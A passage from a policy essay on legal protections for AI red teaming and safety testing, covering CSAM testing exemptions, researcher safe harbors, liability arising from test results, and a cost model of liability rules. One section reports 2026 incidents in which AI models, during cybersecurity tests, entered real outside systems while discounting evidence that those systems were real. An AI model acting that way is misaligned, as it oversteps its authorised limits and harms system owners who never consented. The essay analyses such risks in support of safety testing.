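Child-safety groups welcomed the defense but objected that it does not require anyone to test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a duty to use the new provision, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The IWF also calls for mandatory assessment before an AI system goes on sale in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026). The IWF identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

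The objection is a good one because the developers who apply for authorization will probably be those that already take the problem seriously. But a duty to test would have limits. Offenders often modify models they can download and run on their own computers, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that checks before release cannot fully prevent this. A general duty would also be hard to combine with a short list of authorized testers, because either the minister would have to authorize far more developers or the few existing testers would have to examine every developer's models.

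In December 2026 Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a broader duty, which would have required independent tests of the most advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that the United States and China dominate the development of such models, and that Britain could lose access to them if it regulated alone. This argument is weaker against a narrow duty to test for CSAM, which most countries already prohibit.

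### A federal safe harbor in the United States

American federal law has no exception for red teaming either. It bans computer-generated child abuse images that are indistinguishable from real ones, and images altered to show a real, identifiable child. A defendant charged with possession has a defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a company that runs thousands of prompts.

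In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the Constitution protects the private possession of wholly invented child abuse images at home, even if they are obscene, and the government appealed. A right based on the privacy of the home would be of little use to a company testing a model in its offices. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses how American and British law differ on AI-generated images.

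Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, proposes that Congress pass a narrow safe harbor for companies that red team their models for CSAM. Because offenders could pose as safety testers, Mithani reports, Pfefferkorn would protect only people a particular company employs or has hired under contract. That would exclude most impostors, but also independent academics.

The executive branch could act without Congress. The Department of Justice could state in a "comfort letter" that it will not prosecute such testing, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one. A company could also make a private agreement with the department, but Pfefferkorn notes that this would not work for the whole industry. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws against possessing CSAM. These exemptions do not bind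 federal prosecutors, and they differ from state-law defenses for violations that red teaming uncovers.

Thorn's experience is some evidence that the legal risk deters testing. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that the organization would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were lawful. Its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners that are allowed to hold CSAM, which slows their work. Thorn exists to fight child abuse, so a lack of interest cannot explain its restraint. Pfefferkorn has found that some people in Congress resist a safe harbor because they think large technology companies deserve punishment and see it as a favor to them.

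Senator John Cornyn's PROACTIV AI Data Act (S. 2381), introduced in July 2025, would protect a different activity, the screening of training data. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers used to train image generators, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. Because federal law punishes *knowing* possession, a developer that never examines its data is in some ways safer than one that looks and finds something, just as CompuServe was safer from liability than Prodigy because it didn't moderate what its users posted.

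The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on screening, and it would limit the liability of developers that follow the guidance. The protection would not cover serious misconduct, such as intentional or reckless wrongdoing. Existing federal law sets similar limits on the protection for companies that report CSAM to NCMEC. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not enact it by early January 2027. Even if it passes, a developer that cleans its data and then tests the finished model for CSAM would need the protection that Pfefferkorn proposes.

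### Outside researchers

Researchers who do not work for a developer face additional risks. Many companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what red teamers try to do. The company can close the researcher's account and may be able to sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, prohibits access to a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It is unclear how either law applies to a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards.

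Account bans are the more immediate problem. When the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films, the company banned his account and then the replacements he opened.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, et al., 2024) asks developers to make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting weaknesses. The second is a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or it could give reasons for each suspension and offer an independent appeal. Researchers need both commitments because each protects against only one of these risks.

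The paper also criticizes companies that reserve the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Under Section 230(c)(2) a judge decides that, whereas here the decision would fall to the company that the research might embarrass. An independent reviewer would solve this problem, though companies worry that a looser policy would also protect people who only want to misuse a model. Providing access through trusted bodies partly addresses that concern, but it favors researchers with good connections.

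Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal, and companies have adopted parts of it. OpenAI extended its safe harbor for security researchers to academic research on model safety. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited outsiders up to $15,000 for finding ways around its safeguards. Such programs give selected researchers permission to test particular systems, but someone studying a problem the company did not ask about may still be unprotected.

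Government has done less. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith *security* research, a term that may not cover tests for racial bias or dangerous advice. The policy also does not stop companies from suing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI bias and similar problems from section 1201, although the Department of Justice had supported the idea. The office found that the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' terms and account controls, not from section 1201. If that is right, a copyright exemption would not have helped much, and the case for a technical safe harbor is stronger.

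In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, a standard promise that other companies can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, agrees not to sue over it, and waives terms of service that would forbid it. The promise covers only the adopting company's own systems. It does not bind prosecutors or a film studio whose characters appear in the test images, and it gives no protection against CSAM laws.

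### Harm to third parties

All these proposals assume that a test's effects stay within the test, but in 2026 some did not. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents involving their own models.

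The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part. A developer that breaks into a system by accident may not have committed a crime, since anti-hacking laws generally require intent. But the owner could still sue for negligence to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Broad liability protection for safety testing could block that suit.

Tests of dangerous abilities are among the most useful and the most likely to go wrong, so developers who fear liability for harm to outside systems might avoid them. A liability shield could reduce that fear, and Good Samaritan laws often excuse a doctor's ordinary carelessness for a similar reason. But the doctor's patient was already in danger and stood to gain from the help, while the owner of an outside system was not in danger until the test began. The developer is also in the best position to check that a test is properly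 isolated, and would have less reason to check if someone else had to pay for a mistake.

Existing protections mostly don't cover harm to outsiders. The UK's list of excused offenses does not include computer misuse, and the Department of Justice's policy covers only research designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. A sensible protection would likewise excuse an offense that a tester cannot avoid, such as creating an illegal image while testing for CSAM, but leave the developer liable for carelessly harming outsiders. Strict liability would compensate outsiders more reliably, but it would give even a careful developer a reason to avoid the riskiest tests.

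## Protecting developers who find risks in their own systems

Criminal-law defenses for testers determine whether a developer may run a test, but not what happens to the results. Suppose a red team reports that a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, and the developer fixes most of the problem before release. If the chatbot later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can demand the report and show it to a jury, while a competitor that never tested for the problem would have no report to hand over.

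### How a test result becomes evidence

In a negligence case, a test report can help the plaintiff prove both carelessness and causation. It shows that the harm was foreseeable, because the developer's own staff described it in advance. It also lets the jury compare the danger with the price of a remedy. If engineers wrote that a $100,000 filter would prevent an expected $1 million of harm, the company will struggle to explain why it did not install one. The report also supports causation because it is evidence that the model can cause this kind of harm, which the developer might otherwise dispute.

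Knowing about a risk can also increase the damages a developer pays. Courts may award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant that consciously disregarded a serious risk. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that a company can present its testing as proof of reasonable care, but that the same records may expose it to punitive damages.

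Ignorance is not a complete defense, because a developer must also guard against risks it should have discovered. But a plaintiff who argues that the developer should have run a test must show what the test would have found and that the developer would have acted on the result. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this is often too hard to prove with opaque AI models. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the negligence itself is clear. Even so, most plaintiffs' lawyers would rather have an existing report as evidence than argue about what an unperformed test would have shown.

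### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Monitoring produces the same kind of record as testing, as *Raine v. OpenAI* illustrates. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. According to Tech Policy Press, the suit alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. The family's *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's "own systems tracked but never stopped".

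The family filed that amended complaint in October 2025, changing the accusation against OpenAI from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. TIME (2025) reported that the change could raise the damages but would require the family to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The flags are obvious evidence for that claim. Without them, the conversations would still exist, but the family would have to argue that OpenAI should have noticed the risks.

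OpenAI relies on its safety work too. In its answer to the suit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the company said it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and the model had passed. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week. A good testing program can help a developer, as OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors did in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but the developer cannot know in advance whether it will help its own case or the plaintiff's more.

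The flags in *Raine* came from software, but the suits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern warnings from people. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert police about the alleged shooter, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The province has also sued, alleging negligence and unsafe design (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A ruling on that argument would not decide whether an internal warning obliges a company to call the police.

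### Do lawsuits discourage testing?

Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from looking for risks in their own systems, though it is not the only cause. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for dangers in their products, since bad results can damage their reputation. For cars and chemicals, regulators counter this by setting standards or demanding tests. AI developers face much less of this pressure, although recent American statutes require the largest ones to adopt safety protocols. The problem is more serious in AI because most of the expertise needed to find the risks is inside the companies that would be sued over them.

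In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) uses cognitive science to reach a similar conclusion. People expect AI systems to behave like humans and are bad at predicting when they will not. Developers could discover much of this unexpected behavior by testing, but they have the least incentive to do so. Rane proposes that courts presume AI behavior is unpredictable and let developers rebut the presumption by publishing detailed results and evidence from independent tests. This would give developers that test and publish more protection in court and leave the others fully exposed to liability.

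Rane goes too far in claiming that the makers of the main closed AI systems publish no such analyses, since OpenAI cited a public safety scorecard in its answer in *Raine*. Neither author measures how often the fear of lawsuits has stopped a test, and the large developers plainly do a lot of testing. That fear is more likely to affect which tests they run, or what employees are willing to write down, than to make them stop testing altogether.

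### A worked example

A hypothetical developer that cares only about money is deciding whether to test its system for a possible harm. The harm would cost $100 million and has a 2% chance of happening. A test costs $50,000 and a fix costs $100,000, and together they reduce the chance to 1%. If the harm happens, courts hold the developer liable for all of it in 30% of cases without a test and 80% of cases with one.

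Doing nothing costs the developer 2% × 30% × $100 million, or $0.6 million on average. Testing and fixing costs 1% × 80% × $100 million, or $0.8 million, plus $0.15 million for the work, for a total of $0.95 million. The developer therefore does nothing, even though spending $0.15 million would have prevented an expected $1 million of harm.

The result depends on how much testing raises a developer's chance of losing in court. If that chance were below 45% after testing, instead of 80%, testing and fixing would be cheaper than doing nothing, even without a new law. Nobody knows the real figures. If juries usually treat testing as a sign of care, the case for protection is weak.

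The table shows the developer's expected cost under different rules, in millions of dollars. The last column shows the expected loss that victims would bear themselves when the developer chooses the cheapest option.

| Rule | Do nothing | Test only | Test and fix | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | **0.60** | 1.65 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Testing alone never counts against the developer | 0.60 | 1.65 | **0.45** | 0.70 |
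| Test results barred as evidence | 0.60 | 0.65 | **0.45** | 0.70 |
| Defense for problems found and fixed | 0.60 | 1.65 | **0.15** | 1.00 |
| Immunity for anyone who tests | 0.60 | **0.05** | 0.15 | 2.00 |
| Strict liability, no protection | 2.00 | 2.05 | **1.15** | 0.00 |
| Liability in 80% of cases for failing to test | 1.60 | 1.65 | **0.95** | 0.20 |

### Disregarding the test, or hiding it

The mildest protection is a rule that testing alone never worsens the developer's position. In the example, a developer that tested and fixed the problem it found would face the same 30% odds as one that never tested, so its cost would fall to $0.45 million. A developer that ignored a bad result would still face the 80% odds. Article 7 similarly protects a host's search but not its failure to act on what it finds.

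This rule would probably not help OpenAI in *Raine*, because the family objects to what the company did after its software flagged the messages. It would also be hard to apply. A judge would have to tell jurors to ignore that the developer searched for risks but to consider how it responded to what it found, and jurors may not be able to separate the two.

A simpler protection would bar the use of test results as evidence, and American law already has narrow versions of this. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but the rule does not cover tests the developer ran before the injury. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a closer precedent because, since 1996, it has let lenders that voluntarily test themselves for discrimination keep the results out of discrimination cases if they correct the likely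 violations they find.

Without such a condition, the bar would also protect a developer that found a danger and did not fix it. In the example, that protection would lower the cost of ignoring the result from $1.65 million to $0.65 million. Fixing the problem would still cost less, at $0.45 million, but only because the fix itself is cheap.

The bar would also keep useful information from the public. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs' investigations have probably helped expose dangerous products, and cites research on their role in car recalls. Lenders lose their protection if they publish their test results or use them in their own defense. Under an AI law with the same terms, developers would lose their protection for publishing safety results, which is the opposite of what Rane wants.

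### Defenses for developers that find and fix problems

An affirmative defense for developers who find and fix problems rewards the repair itself. If the defense always succeeded, testing and fixing would cost the developer only the $0.15 million it spent on the work. But if a fix only halves a risk, the parties can dispute whether the problem was really fixed. If the defense defeated only half of the claims the developer would otherwise lose, the cost would be $0.55 million, barely less than the cost of doing nothing, so a vague defense may change very little.

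Colorado included a defense of this type in SB 24-205, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A developer had a defense if it could prove that it discovered and cured a violation through red teaming, user feedback or internal review, and that it followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement, so the clause is more useful as a model for drafters than as a guide to current Colorado law.

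Texas's HB 149, in force since January 1, 2026, has a looser version, under which a defendant cannot be found liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming. The clause itself does not require the defendant to fix the violation, though another part of the act gives companies 60 days to do so after the attorney general notifies them. Most of the act's prohibitions also require intent, so a developer that finds an unintended problem during a test has usually not violated the act.

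The defenses in the Texas and Colorado laws apply only when the state's attorney general enforces the statute. A family like the Raines would sue for negligence or a defective product, and neither law would prevent them from using the developer's test results as evidence. The laws therefore protect developers from their own test results much less than the references to red teaming suggest.

### Immunity and token testing

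Immunity for anyone who tests would remove the legal risk, and with it the legal incentive to fix what the test finds. In the example, the developer could pay $0.05 million for a test, ignore the result and owe nothing. The risk would stay at 2%, and victims would bear the whole expected loss of $2 million. If the law did not define what counts as a test, the developer could run a cheaper one that was unlikely to find anything.

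The RISE Act of 2025, a Senate bill from Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, would give AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. A developer could not be sued over a tool's errors if it had published a description of the model and its design instructions and told professionals about known failures. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure. This conditional immunity, or safe harbor, would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

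Disclosure can help a doctor decide when to distrust a tool, and an injured patient could still sue the doctor. But a developer that discloses a failure does not have to repair it, and a developer that never looks for failures has fewer known ones to disclose. The bill would not apply to a teenager using a chatbot at home.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed broad immunity for AI companies when he testified to a Senate committee in March (Carson 2026, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*). He argued that Congress would be locking in rules for an industry whose future it cannot predict, as it did for websites in 1996. He called Section 230(c)(2) a "very reasonable" correction of *Stratton Oakmont*. He also described a view that (c)(1) was unnecessary because courts could have worked out rules for users' content case by case. He would accept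 safe harbors for companies that undergo independent review, as part of a federal framework that might also require liability insurance.

Outside review makes it harder for developers to test only for show, but the reviewers may need protection too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a safe harbor for auditors and researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure and sensitive information. Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine, and may refuse to audit the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity and warn against a "liability gap", in which neither the auditor nor the developer would be liable for a harm the audit covered.

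That is a sensible answer to the worry about uncompensated victims, but it doesn't solve the developer's own problem. If a developer invites auditors in, their report of its faults will be more credible than an internal one because the developer doesn't control them, and therefore more useful to a plaintiff.

Another way to prevent token testing is to define good practice in advance. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, suggests that companies or a standards body could set best practices, and that following them would in effect give a developer a safe harbor. A company with a better method could ignore the standard and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. However, developers would be helping to write the standards they are judged by.

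### A duty to test instead

Every shield in the table leaves victims with part of the loss, but they do better under the milder shields than under no shield, because the developer reduces the risk. For example, when testing alone does not count against the developer, victims' unpaid loss falls from $1.4 million to $0.7 million. A duty to test would reduce that loss further. If failing to test brought liability in 80% of cases, doing nothing would cost the developer $1.6 million, so it would test and fix for $0.95 million instead, and victims would bear only $0.2 million.

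A duty to test also leads developers to make more expensive repairs. Testing and fixing benefit society if together they cost less than the $1 million of harm they prevent, which leaves up to $0.95 million for the fix after the cost of testing. A developer protected only by the rule that testing alone does not count would spend up to $0.25 million on a fix, because beyond that doing nothing is cheaper. Under the duty to test, it would spend up to $0.75 million.

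Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm whether or not it had looked, so it would have the right incentive at every price up to $0.95 million, even without a shield. But law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants need not prove negligence, but they must still prove a defect, and a test report may help them do it.

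Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would become more costly to the developer. Strict liability also works badly when a company cannot pay the damages. If the developer in the example had only $10 million, doing nothing would cost it $0.2 million, while testing and fixing would cost $0.25 million, so it would not test. Under negligence, a careful developer has some chance of escaping liability and surviving.

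His proposals include extra damages against developers that harm someone after failing to hire independent investigators. He doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and let independent parties check the work. In November 2026, three members of Congress outlined a bill with a similar approach. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and does not mention a liability shield.

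A legal duty to test for dangers that regulators can already name, such as help with biological weapons, is better than protection from liability because it also applies to developers that would never volunteer. A duty is less useful for dangers nobody has thought of, since a rule cannot specify a test for them. A developer that finds such a danger through testing beyond its legal duties has a better claim to protection, provided it acts on what it finds.
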